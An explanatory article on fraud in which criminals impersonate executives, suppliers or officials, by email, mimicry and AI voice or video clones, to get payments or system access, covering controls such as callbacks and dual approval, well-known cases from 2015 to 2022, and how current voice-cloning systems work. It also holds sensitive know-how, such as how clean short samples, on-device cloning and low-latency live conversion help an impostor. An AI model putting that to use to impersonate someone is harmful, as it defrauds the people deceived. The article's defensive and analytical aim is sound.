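# AI impersonation of people who control funds and critical systems

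## How a request in someone's name moves money or opens a system

AI impersonation is the use of machine-generated speech, video or text to pass as a particular person. Criminals use it on people who can pay out money, reset a password or operate equipment, because one such person's consent can be enough to do so. It is a form of social engineering, the practice, much older than AI, of getting money or access by deceiving people rather than breaking technical defences. Machine learning has added the voice clone, synthetic speech that a program generates from a recording of a person to sound like them. The broader term, deepfake, covers audio, images or video of a person that a machine-learning system has generated or altered to pass as real.

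An employee in the accounts department of a manufacturing firm might receive an email one afternoon that appears to come from the chief executive but was written by someone else. According to the email, the firm is about to buy a competitor, the deal has to close that day, and €400,000 must go to an account abroad. It adds that nobody else may know before the announcement, and that the chief executive is boarding a flight and cannot take calls, but a lawyer will be in touch with the details. An hour later, someone claiming to be the lawyer phones. The employee enters the payment, a manager releases it, and by the next morning the money has left the foreign account.

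The example is invented, but its parts are standard. Investigators classify such a case as business email compromise, fraud in which a false or hijacked business identity induces a payment. The name is now too narrow, because the definition in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, covers phone numbers and virtual meeting applications as well as email accounts. Under that definition, the FBI received 24,768 complaints for 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Social engineering by phone call or voice message is also called vishing.

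### The path of the request

Before making contact, an impostor has to find out who makes the organisation's payments, which is often easy. Many organisations publish their staff's names, roles and email addresses, as BACS, the Swiss federal cybersecurity office, points out in *CEO-Fraud*. Other impostors ring up and ask about the company's structure, finance staff and payment process. They may target a new starter, or write in the name of somebody who is away and hard to reach, according to Lloyds Bank's *CEO fraud*. To send the message, they usually break into the chief executive's mailbox or set up an address one letter different from the real one, according to *CEO fraud*, a guide from the Belgian banking federation Febelfin.

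The employee must then believe both that the message comes from the chief executive and that the chief executive would plausibly ask for this. The story of the acquisition makes the request plausible. Europol's *CEO/Business Email Compromise (BEC) Fraud*, a one-page warning for companies, lists a merger or a tax inspection among the usual pretexts, along with phrases such as "The company trusts you" and "I am currently unavailable". The demand for secrecy keeps the employee from asking a colleague who might know better, haste discourages second thoughts, and the flight explains why there is no point in phoning. The lawyer seems to confirm the request independently but belongs to the same gang. Febelfin describes this role as optional, played by fraudsters who have assumed the identity of a lawyer or consultancy and who confirm the transaction and repeat that it is urgent and confidential.

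Sometimes the recipient discovers the impersonation by luck. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) retells a true story from Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, about a well-written email marked "urgent" that appeared to come from the recipient's boss and demanded an immediate payment. The boss was sitting next to the recipient at the time.

The request then needs approval from the person whose consent releases a payment, a credential or a control action; a company may have one or several such approvers. In Europol's outline, the impostor asks the employee to depart from the normal authorisation procedure, which an alert employee may notice. But a false request can also pass through the normal procedure undetected. One respondent to the annual payments fraud survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026), a US body for corporate treasury staff,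 described how a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps".

The bank sees no sign of a break-in, because a genuine customer has logged in properly and ordered the payment. British regulators call this authorised push payment fraud. The term distinguishes it from theft by stolen password, since the victim makes the payment.

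Stolen money seldom stays in the first account it reaches. That account is usually a mule, a term for a person or account that receives and passes on criminal funds. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the UK payments regulator, also defines a second-generation mule, an account that receives funds from another mule and never directly from the victim. Each transfer puts another bank, and often another country, between the victim and the money. After a fraud in February 2026 against the Italian private bank Fideuram, the missing part of the money passed through a network of overseas accounts and into cryptocurrency, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

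Two linked cases from the FBI show how such a request moves money and how the transfer can be stopped. In March 2025 an elderly buyer of a property in Missouri received wire instructions from what seemed to be the title company and sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had the account frozen. Its owner was also a victim. Someone running a different scam had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank about the wire, and the sending bank recalled it.

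Such recoveries depend on speed. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. In the AFP survey, 30% of the companies that experienced payments fraud recovered more than three-quarters of what they lost, and 20% recovered nothing.

### Who is imitated, who approves and who runs systems

Impostors mostly pose as executives and suppliers. They also pose as lawyers and officials, either to make the request or to support it. The people they impersonate may not learn of the fraud until it is over. Being well known exposes these people, because interviews and conference talks leave recordings that impostors can use.

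Approvers are less visible but matter more to the impostor. They don't have to be senior. An accounts clerk who can release payments is a better target than a director without that authority. An impostor can benefit from either imitating a finance director or deceiving one.

Impostors can also target people who run systems or hold credentials, such as help-desk staff, network administrators and control-room operators. The request follows the same path as one for payment, except that the employee issues a new password, changes a setting or installs a program instead of transferring money, and the impostor then makes use of that change instead of moving the money on. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* warned that impostors in business email compromise do not always ask for a transfer of funds; some want personnel records. The phone frauds that AFP lists include calls in which the caller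 tells employees to install malicious apps on company phones, supposedly to clear up fraudulent charges.

Mistakes by staff at mobile phone companies can damage other people's defences. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades these staff to move a customer's number to a device the criminal holds. Anyone who then calls that number to verify a request reaches the criminal instead of the customer. The FBI logged 971 SIM-swap complaints in 2025.

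### What an impostor needs, and what AI makes cheaper

An impostor needs knowledge of the organisation, a way to reach the approver, a credible identity, and a reason for haste and secrecy. AI helps much more with some of these than with others.

AI has changed the credible identity most. A caller without AI had to be a good mimic or choose a victim who had never heard the boss speak. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) explains that recordings from interviews, conferences and company videos can now supply the voice. A cloning system can then make it say anything. The FBI notes that chat generators quickly produce official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive. Clumsy phrasing, once a warning sign, is now only a weak one.

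Criminals have always been able to invent a reason for haste easily, such as an acquisition or a tax inspection, and AI mainly helps foreign criminals tell the story in good Italian or English. AI helps somewhat more with gathering knowledge about the target. A language model can sort through published material faster than a person can, but it cannot find on a website which invoice is due on Friday. Criminals tend to get facts like that from a hijacked mailbox, which also lets them send the request through a channel the victim trusts. In AFP's survey, 39% of organisations reported genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted.

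Cloning a chief executive's voice does not let an impostor answer the executive's phone. Taking control of a phone number or mailbox requires separate methods, most of them older than voice cloning. Checking the channel can therefore expose an impostor even when the voice is a perfect forgery that careful listening cannot detect.

It is hard to tell how often companies encounter the new methods. Among organisations in AFP's survey that had experienced payments fraud, 70% named business email compromise or other fraudulent email as a source and 7% named a deepfake attempt. The 7% figure could be too low, because victims may not recognise a good forgery. It could also be too high, because AFP's category includes vishing (voice phishing), which a caller can do without AI.

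### Callback

A callback means checking a request by contacting the supposed sender on a number or account already on file, never one that came with the request. The check happens while the recipient is deciding whether to believe the request, before anyone approves it. In the invented example, the employee would call the chief executive's usual mobile number and wait if there was no answer.

Xavier (2025) argues in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* that confirming a request over a second, independent channel forces an attacker to control both channels at the same time. An impostor who can imitate a voice on an outgoing call would also have to intercept an incoming one.

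This check works only if the second channel is independent, and companies can lose that independence through ordinary mistakes. J.P. Morgan warns its business clients against accepting an inbound call as confirmation, since a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's email may know that a callback is due and call first. It also warns against using a phone number from the email or speaking to whoever answers. In one of its scenarios, the employee correctly calls the supplier's accounts department, but the department forwards the question to the finance chief's email account, which the impostor has already taken over. Companies may also wrongly assume that somebody made the call. In another of the bank's scenarios, a company dismisses an alert about a suspicious payment and later learns that a junior employee skipped the callback.

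A respondent to AFP's survey made the second of these errors, but two accidents prevented a loss. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts payable team tried to confirm them by calling the number in the email, which the impostor presumably answered. The company's system then failed to record the new details properly, so the payment went to the real client. When the impostor complained, the company sent a wire, but it bounced because the fraudulent account could not accept wires.

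A callback can fail even when staff carry it out correctly, because it relies on the number on file being right and still reaching its owner. An attacker may have already changed the supplier's contact details through a fraudulent update, or taken over the owner's number with a SIM swap.

### Dual approval

Dual approval requires two people to consent before a payment or other sensitive action goes ahead. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* advises companies to consider it for transfers. Its strength depends on whether one person can be wrong without the other being wrong too.

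Suppose that a fraudulent request deceives any one approver 10% of the time. The chance that it deceives both is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given that the first was deceived)

If two approvers each miss 10% of fraudulent requests and judge independently, both will miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%. Of a thousand fraudulent requests, ten get through, compared with a hundred if there were only one approver. If the second approver signs whatever the first has signed, 10% still get through, so the second signature adds no protection.

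In most offices, the second approver sometimes relies on the first and sometimes judges independently. If the second relies on the first with probability r, the chance that both consent is 0.10 × [r + (1 − r) × 0.10]. At r = 0.5 this is 5.5%, so relying on the first approver half the time loses half the benefit of the rule.

A second approver adds little protection when both approvers face the same convincing forgery, even if they never speak to each other. If nine fraudulent requests in ten are clumsy and deceive any given approver 1% of the time, while the tenth is excellent and succeeds 90% of the time, each approver errs in about 10% of cases. Both err in 8.1% of cases, nearly all of which involve the excellent forgery.

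A second approver can restore the independence by using different evidence, for example by making her own callback instead of rereading the email that convinced her colleague. This is harder when the person who was deceived outranks the person who should check. Il Post reported that at Fideuram the deceived chairman himself asked the finance director to start the transfers. A finance director in that position hears the request from a real superior who sincerely believes in it.

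### Limits and delays

A payment limit reduces the loss from a transfer by capping how much one person can release or how much can go out in a day. A delay holds a payment, or a change to a supplier's bank details, for hours or days before it takes effect. This postpones both the transfer and the onward movement of the money, which is when it becomes hard to recover.

A limit stops a fraudulent payment only if the payment is unusually large. An impostor who has read the company's mail knows what it normally pays, and can ask for that amount or for several smaller sums. A delay helps only if, during the wait, the real chief executive lands, a supplier asks where its money is, or a colleague makes the callback. In the case of the hijacked supplier mailbox from AFP's survey, the scammer's new bank details went into the system before the treasury department could confirm them. A hold on changed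 details would close that gap.

When the money happens to stay in the receiving account, victims may have time to recover it, as they would if the payment had been delayed. In a case from August 2025, home buyers wired over $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. Their real attorneys made no progress with the receiving bank, but when the FBI asked for a freeze, the full amount was still in the account.

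Delays also slow every honest payment that is urgent, a drawback the other controls mostly don't have. Companies therefore allow exceptions, and they are most likely to make one for an urgent request from the chief executive.

### Checking the payee's name

The last control is a name check just before the transfer. The payer enters the intended recipient's name, and the banks compare it with the name on the receiving account. In Britain this service, Confirmation of Payee, covers more than 99% of transactions over the country's two main systems for same-day bank transfers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Anti-fraud tool Confirmation of Payee expanded to hundreds of more firms*. The European Union and Australia have similar services, and in some places the law requires banks to offer the check.

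Pay.UK, which runs the British Confirmation of Payee service, first designed it for payments that go astray by accident, according to *Pay.UK discusses the evolution of Confirmation of Payee with tell.money*. Someone who mistypes an account number learns of the error when the name on the account doesn't match the person she means to pay. The check works equally well against an impostor who claims that a supplier has changed banks and gives the number of a mule's account, because the mule's name differs from the supplier's.

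The bank's name check assumes, though, that the payer has the right name. In the invented example, the false lawyer supplies both the account number and the name of the company that holds the account, so the bank reports a match. The match may reassure the employee, but it shows only that the account belongs to the company the impostor told her to pay.

A request to reset a password or change a setting on a machine involves no payee to check and no receiving bank that could freeze a transfer. Callback, dual approval and delay still apply and depend on the same assumptions. But an impostor can use a new password within seconds, and changing it back does not recover anything the impostor has already copied.

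## 2015 to 2022: masks, the first reported voice clones and cases wrongly blamed on AI

Impostors were obtaining large sums by phone well before anyone reported a cloned voice. One of them was Gilbert Chikli, a Franco-Israeli fraudster who targeted some of France's biggest companies and fled to Israel in 2009 after prosecutors charged him. The Local reported the testimony of one victim, a former director at the bank Crédit Lyonnais. A man claiming to be the bank's president phoned her and told her to do whatever a secret service agent would soon ask. The supposed agent then said he was investigating money laundering and terrorism and needed money to dismantle a criminal network. She handed one million euros to a stranger in the bathroom of a Paris bar.

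### The minister in the silicone mask

In 2015 and 2016 Chikli and an associate, Anthony Lasarevitsch, ran a similar fraud in the name of Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister. Their group asked politicians and wealthy executives to help pay for "secret operations carried out by the French state", according to Monaco Tribune (2020). The approach began with a phone call. In the video meeting that followed, someone wore a silicone mask of Le Drian's face, according to Cydney Contreras's article for the US television channel Oxygen. The impostor sat at a fake official desk with flags and a portrait of François Hollande, then president.

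The secret operation explained why a minister would be asking them for money, and gave them a reason not to check with the ministry.

The group targeted more than 150 people. Only three paid, but together they lost more than €55 million. Those named in court included the Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of Ismaili Muslims, and a Turkish business tycoon, according to BBC's *Le Drian case*.

Chikli and Lasarevitsch denied the charges. In March 2020 a Paris court sentenced Chikli to 11 years in prison and fined him €2 million. Lasarevitsch received seven years and a €1 million fine. Four of five other defendants received sentences ranging from a suspended 15 months to five years, and the fifth went free. An appeals court later cut Chikli's term to ten years and upheld Lasarevitsch's, Courthouse News reported.

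### The energy firm, 2019

On a Friday afternoon in March 2019, a caller whom the chief executive of a British energy firm believed to be the head of its German parent company told him to send €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary within the hour. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, later made the case public without naming the companies, and the case became known as the first theft by voice clone.

The impostors called three times, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). After the transfer, they called to say that the parent company had sent a reimbursement, and later that day they called again to ask for a second payment. By then the executive was suspicious, because the reimbursement had not arrived and the latest call came from an Austrian number, so he phoned his boss directly. While he was talking to the real Johannes,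 as he called his boss, a false Johannes was demanding to speak to him. He described this in an email that the insurer, Euler Hermes, gave to The Washington Post, whose report appears in the Daily Herald's *An AI first*. The callback exposed the fraud, but the first payment had already gone. The thieves moved it from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere, and Euler Hermes covered the whole loss.

The evidence that a machine produced the voice is thin. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, said that the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The two men had spoken directly several times. But nobody recorded the call, and the insurer did not know which software the thieves had used. Kirsch believed it was a commercial product. He tried one such product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. His test showed that thieves could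 have cloned a voice in 2019, but not that they did so in this case. The police ended their inquiry, and investigators had identified no suspects.

Nicolas Obin, who researches speech synthesis at the Paris institute Ircam, doubted the story and told journalism.design that he was more inclined to think it was an ordinary telephone impersonation. A year later, the security company Nisos gave some support to that view in *The Rise of Synthetic Audio Deepfakes* (2020). Its researchers judged that the technology was not yet good enough to imitate a person through an entire phone call, and the energy firm's executive had taken several. A third possibility is that the thieves stitched together pieces of genuine recordings. The Wall Street Journal mentioned this method but noted that it would probably require many hours of recordings.

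There are still reasons to take the insurer's account seriously. A mimic would have had to copy a particular executive well enough to convince someone who knew his voice. Cloning software was also easy to get, since the start-up Lyrebird let anyone make a synthetic voice from about a minute of speech. Such a voice might have answered slowly or sounded odd, but Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security company Symantec, told The Washington Post that thieves explained glitches and delays by saying the speaker was in a lift, in a car or rushing to catch a flight.

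Marie-Christine Kragh, who headed Euler Hermes's insurance against fraud by impostors on the phone, told the trade publication Tech Monitor that 65 cases had caused €165 million of losses between 2016 and 2019. The average loss was about €2.5 million, more than ten times what the energy firm lost. Kragh suspected that voice clones had played a part in other clients' cases. According to Tech Monitor, the insurer had been able to prove it in only one case, but "prove" may overstate the evidence because there was no recording.

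### The $35 million transfers, 2020

The second reported theft was more than a hundred times larger. The only public evidence that it involved a cloned voice is one sentence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner's Appointment* (2021). The department was asking a federal court in Washington to let one of its lawyers collect bank records for prosecutors in Dubai, and it took its summary of the crime from the prosecutors' request.

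On 15 January 2020, according to that summary, a company's branch manager received a call that seemed to come from headquarters. The caller, who sounded like the company's director, said by phone and by email that the company was about to acquire another company and that a lawyer named Martin Zelner would coordinate the purchase. The manager then received emails from "Zelner", including a letter in which the director appeared to authorise him, and sent $35 million to several accounts on Zelner's instructions. Emirati investigators traced the money through a network involving at least 17 defendants, some of them unidentified.

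The department's only claim about the voice was that the Emirati investigation had revealed the use of "deep voice" technology to simulate the director. The department mentioned no recording, program, expert analysis or confession.

The Emirati investigators may have had proof that they left out of their request. The request concerned two transfers, together worth about $416,000, to accounts at Centennial Bank in the United States, and an American judge did not need to know how the caller had produced his voice to release the bank's records. The investigators had also identified some of the defendants, so they may have had a seized computer or a confession, neither of which was available in the energy firm's case. They were therefore better placed than the insurer to make the claim, but outsiders can't check it.

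Even if the voice was a clone, its contribution is hard to judge. By the department's account, the manager acted on all the communications together, including the emails and the forged letter. The fraud closely follows an older pattern involving a secretive chief executive and a helpful lawyer. A criminal with access to the right mailbox and help from a passable mimic might have obtained the same payments.

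Some later accounts also misidentified the person who was deceived. Forbes, which found the court document, at first described the victim as a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates, and i-aml's *UAE Police* still has that wording. A later version of the Forbes article has "a branch manager of a Japanese company in Hong Kong". Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the passage about the company's branch manager in full, yet describes him as the company's banker. The difference affects what can be learned from the case, because the company's own manager ordered the transfers, whereas deceiving a banker would have meant that the bank failed to verify its customer.

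### The false Volkov, 2021

In the spring of 2021, politicians in Britain, the Netherlands and the Baltic states discovered that an impostor had spoken to them on video calls, posing as Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the imprisoned Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Several of the politicians blamed a deepfake, and some of the press repeated this as fact. *Dutch MPs in video conference with deep fake imitation* (NL Times, 2021) reported that a parliamentary committee had talked to "a moving image created by artificial intelligence".

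The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters* traces how the claim spread. On 22 April Rihards Kols, who chaired the Latvian parliament's foreign affairs committee, posted two pictures that supposedly showed the real Volkov and the impostor. Volkov shared them the same day. He wrote that the impostor's face looked like his own, wondered how anyone had put it on the call, and welcomed readers to "the deep-fake era". The next day Kols and his Estonian and Lithuanian counterparts issued a joint statement warning of media manipulated and generated by AI, though none of them had offered technical evidence.

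The callers were Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, a Russian duo known as Vovan and Lexus who have tricked many Western politicians and celebrities into phone calls. They told The Verge that Stolyarov, who looks somewhat like Volkov, had used make-up and well-chosen camera angles. The picture Volkov thought was a deepfake was a real image of him that the pair had copied from a video and used on their accounts.

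The two men are not ideal witnesses, because they deceive people for a living with the approval of Russian state media. However, they supported their account by giving The Verge some of their correspondence with the politicians and a photograph of Stolyarov made up as Volkov, and by posting a video of one of the meetings on YouTube. Their explanation also fits their choice of target, since few Western politicians knew what Volkov looked or sounded like.

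For some of the politicians, what the impostor did and didn't know was a better clue than the face. Marko Mihkelson, who chaired the Estonian parliament's foreign affairs committee, said that the impostor knew how each committee member had voted on a statement about Navalny but could not give an update on Navalny's health in prison. His remarks appear in a news agency report in the CIMPLE database. A stranger could look up the votes, but Navalny's real chief of staff should have had news of his health.

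### The false Klitschko, 2022

The next year several European mayors held video calls with someone who appeared to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* (Meyer, 2022) lists calls with the mayors of Vienna, Berlin, Madrid and Budapest. In at least two cases the invitation came from an email address that imitated the Kyiv mayor's office. Michael Ludwig, the mayor of Vienna, noticed nothing wrong and issued a press release about the conversation.

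The first 15 minutes of the call seemed unremarkable to the staff of Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, according to DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022). Then the caller, who was posing as Klitschko, complained that Ukrainian refugees were cheating the German benefits system, and asked for help sending male refugees home to serve in Ukraine and organising a gay pride parade in Kyiv. He had also asked to speak Russian through an interpreter, although the real Klitschko lived in Hamburg for years and speaks fluent German. Giffey's office ended the call early and announced that the caller was apparently a deepfake. Gergely Karácsony, the mayor of Budapest, blamed "professional deepfake technology".

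The journalist Daniel Laufer compared the published pictures of the call with a YouTube video of an interview Klitschko had given that April. Five images matched frames of the interview exactly, including the facial expressions and the background. Laufer also saw none of the flaws around the moving head that he would have expected from a computer-generated face. He suggested that the callers had cut the interview into short clips beforehand and played them in a suitable order during the conversation, and that the mayors had blamed any jerky transitions on the connection. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer science and media, agreed that this was not a deepfake in the usual sense.

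At the time, the South Tyrolean news site stol.it presented another explanation, that software had altered the lips in the interview footage live to match the caller's words. Laufer's comparison counts against this, because altered lips should differ from those in the original, but five still images can't rule out changes elsewhere in the call. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022). The evidence that AI wasn't used is therefore strong but less complete than in the Volkov affair, where the impostor described his make-up and supplied a photograph of it.

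The original claims still circulate despite the corrections. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *European Politicians Deceived by Deepfake Impersonating Navalny's Chief of Staff* (2021) attributes the Volkov calls to an AI-generated deepfake, and its entry *Deepfake Klitschko Impersonation Deceives European Mayors* (2022) does the same for the calls to the mayors. Labels on both summaries show that AI wrote them. A researcher who counted AI impersonations from such entries would wrongly include one done with make-up.

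### What counts as evidence of AI

People who have been deceived have a reason to blame advanced technology. As The Verge pointed out, it is less embarrassing to fall for a sophisticated AI fake than for two pranksters, and an executive who has sent €220,000 to thieves may feel the same. Insurers and security companies also have a reason to blame it, because they sell protection against new kinds of fraud. These motives are a reason to check the evidence for a claim that AI was used, though they do not show that anyone lied.

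A claim that AI was used is well supported if someone has analysed a recording, investigators have recovered the tool, or the people responsible have confessed. But compression on a phone line can distort a genuine voice, cloning software on a suspect's computer may not have been used in the call, and a confession may be an empty boast. The evidence is stronger when one kind supports another.

A victim's belief that the voice was artificial is much weaker. So is the observation that it sounded exactly like the boss, because people who pay a false boss have nearly always found the voice convincing, whether it came from a program or a mimic. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the point precisely:

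odds of a clone after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence, if a clone) / P(evidence, if a mimic)

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten successful phone impersonations uses a voice clone and the rest use human mimics. If 95% of victims of clones and 90% of victims of mimics say the voice was perfect, such a statement raises the probability of a clone only from 10% to about 10.5%. If a laboratory test flags 80% of cloned recordings and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, a positive result raises the probability from 10% to 64%.

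Victims rarely record their calls, so investigators usually have no audio to test and rely on clues such as suspicious emails, a faultless imitation or an absence of pauses, according to Tech Monitor. An absence of pauses might suggest a synthetic voice because a human impressionist might pause to take instructions from an accomplice. But Shintre described delayed responses as a flaw of synthetic voices, so a pause, or the lack of one, could indicate either a human or a synthetic voice.

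The best-documented voice clone of the period was used in a failed fraud. In June 2020 an employee at a technology company received a voicemail, apparently from the chief executive, asking for a call back to "finalize an urgent business deal". The employee was suspicious and passed the message to the legal department, and Nisos obtained the recording. Its analysts compared the recording's spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound over time, with that of a human voice saying similar words. The pitch and tone of the voicemail jumped about unnaturally. The speech was choppy, had no detectable background noise, and sounded like an ordinary text-to-speech program when played slightly faster. The analysts could not identify the software used to make it.

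Nisos applied the same standard to three cases that Symantec had announced, in which criminals imitated chief executives to obtain transfers. The BBC's *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'* described the audio as "seemingly deepfaked". Nisos noted that no report showed whether Symantec had obtained any recordings. It concluded that without recordings and a forensic analysis, nobody could tell whether the voices were synthetic.

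This standard will miss some real uses of AI, probably including the most successful ones. The Nisos message was recorded because it was a voicemail, and it aroused suspicion partly because it was a poor imitation. A good clone used on a live call may leave no evidence except the account of a victim who is sure he spoke to his boss. Such cases, including the energy firm's, remain suspected uses of AI.

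## 2023 onward: voices cloned from seconds of speech, and whether listeners notice

In January 2023 researchers at Microsoft presented VALL-E, a program that could read any English text aloud in a stranger's voice after hearing three seconds of that person's speech. Lyrebird, the cloning service available at the time of the energy firm's case, had needed about a minute. A few earlier research systems had also worked from three seconds, but *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that they did much worse with people whose voices were not in their training data. An impostor nearly always wants to imitate such a person. VALL-E had learned from 60,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, at least a hundred times as much speech as its predecessors had used.

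### How a program copies a voice

In most current cloning systems, an encoder turns a short recording into a numerical description of the speaker, and a generator produces new speech that matches that description.

The encoder is trained on many recordings of many people until it gives similar descriptions to two recordings of the same person and different descriptions to recordings of different people, whatever they say. In ZONOS3-Mini, a program that the San Francisco company Zyphra released in November 2026, the description is a list of 192 numbers. According to *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026), shifting these numbers in particular directions changes qualities such as how old the speaker seems or the texture of the voice.

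One second of audio contains tens of thousands of measurements, so the generator usually produces a compressed version of the sound rather than the sound wave itself. VALL-E uses a compression program that cuts sound into 75 slices a second and describes each slice with eight codes, each from a list of 1,024. Three seconds of speech become 3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 codes. VALL-E uses these codes as its description of the voice and has no separate speaker encoder.

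A language model, the type of program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, then predicts the new speech slice by slice:

p(c₁, …, c_T | text, sample) = p(c₁ | text, sample) × p(c₂ | c₁, text, sample) × … × p(c_T | c₁, …, c_T₋₁, text, sample)

Here c₁ is the first and most important code of the first slice, c₂ is that of the second, and so on. Each prediction depends on the text, the voice sample and the speech generated so far. A second model fills in the other seven codes of each slice, which carry finer detail, and a decoder turns all the codes back into sound.

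The system took the words from the text and the voice largely from the sample. When the researchers withheld the sample from the first model, a program that measures how alike two voices are scored the output at 0.236 instead of 0.585, while the share of wrong words stayed at 5.9%.

Six people also rated how closely the speech resembled the real speaker, on a scale from 1 to 5. VALL-E scored 4.38, genuine recordings 4.5 and the best earlier program 3.45. On recordings with more varied accents, VALL-E scored 3.81, against 4.29 for genuine speech. It sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words.

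### What cloning takes in 2026

Microsoft described its next version, presented in *VALL-E 2* (2024), as the first system to match human speech from a short sample. This kind of cloning has since become free. In January 2026 the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba released software that clones a voice from three seconds of speech and speaks ten languages. According to the team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), it was trained on more than five million hours of data. ZONOS3-Mini is small enough to run on a phone, and on a Pixel 9 it starts within 0.8 seconds and generates speech as fast as a person talks. Someone who runs such a program on their own device doesn't need an account with a cloning company, which might refuse the job or keep a record of it.

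Findings differ on how much a longer sample helps. In tests for *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the clone's likeness to the original voice dropped sharply with samples shorter than two seconds and stopped improving at about four. In tests of *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, the likeness score rose from 0.56 with five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, though the tests covered only four speakers. With a full minute, the system began to garble words.

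The sample also has to be clean. When background noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speaker, Alania-2 skipped between 29% and 49% of the words. Half a minute from a company video is more useful to an impostor than a long recording from a noisy reception. The language of the recording matters less. An impostor can use an English interview to clone a voice for a call in Italian, with a small loss of likeness.

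### Typing the words or speaking them

A text-to-speech clone says what someone types, which suits a voicemail or a prepared statement. The software itself adds little delay, as Qwen's fastest version produces its first sound 97 milliseconds after it receives the text. But in a conversation the impostor must type each answer, which takes several seconds unless a second program composes the replies.

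With live voice conversion, the impostor speaks into a microphone instead of typing. The program keeps the words but replaces the timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Before the call, the system analyses a sample of the target's voice. During the call, it converts the impostor's speech in short pieces and blends the edges so that the joins don't stand out.

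The program cannot convert a piece of speech until it has received the whole piece and a little of the speech after it. X-VC waits 120 milliseconds for the piece itself, 20 for the blended edge and 100 for the speech that follows. Processing on a single graphics card adds 58 milliseconds, for a total delay of about 0.3 seconds. *MeanVC* (2025) needs about 0.21 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor, and *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.08 seconds. *Zero-VC* (2026) does not wait for any later speech. On a mobile or internet call, most people would blame the connection for such delays, so an impostor no longer needs the excuses about lifts and cars that thieves used in 2019 to explain the pauses.

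The two methods also handle emotion differently. VALL-E copied the emotion and room echo of its sample, so a relaxed interview produced a relaxed clone. Newer programs such as ZONOS3-Mini let the user adjust the emotion separately. Live conversion carries over the impostor's own delivery, so the impostor can sound impatient at the right moment but has to act the part and know how the boss talks.

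Strong emotion may also make conversion less accurate. *PITCH* (2024) measured how well software could tell converted voices from real ones when people were asked to speak in unusual ways, with 50 meaning chance and 100 meaning perfect. For two conversion programs, the scores were 65 and 62 with ordinary speech, 81 and 80 with emotional speech, and 91 and 96 with whispering. Both programs are older than the systems described above, which may handle such speech better.

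Telephone networks discard part of the sound and compress the rest, which can hide the flaws of either kind of clone. Most of the evidence comes from tests of detection software. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, found that one simple detector's error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on compressed speech. Phone quality hurts the impostor only when the voice sample itself comes from a call, because the clone may reproduce the distortion. A video call is harder to fake because it also requires live face-swapping software.

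### What listeners hear

Researchers have tested listeners by asking whether two recordings are of the same person, or whether a recording is real or artificial. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used both tests in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs that cost as little as $5 a month.

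In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of short recordings and judged whether the speaker was the same. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical participant answered "same" about 80% of the time. When the recordings came from two different people with similar voices, the figure was only 11%.

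In the second experiment, another 300 people heard single recordings and had to say whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran three experiments with 50 British listeners each. In one of them, 40 real voices were mixed with 40 clones of the same speakers. Listeners labelled 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones as human. A standard measure of how well people can tell two things apart is

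d′ = z(share of real voices labelled human) − z(share of clones labelled human)

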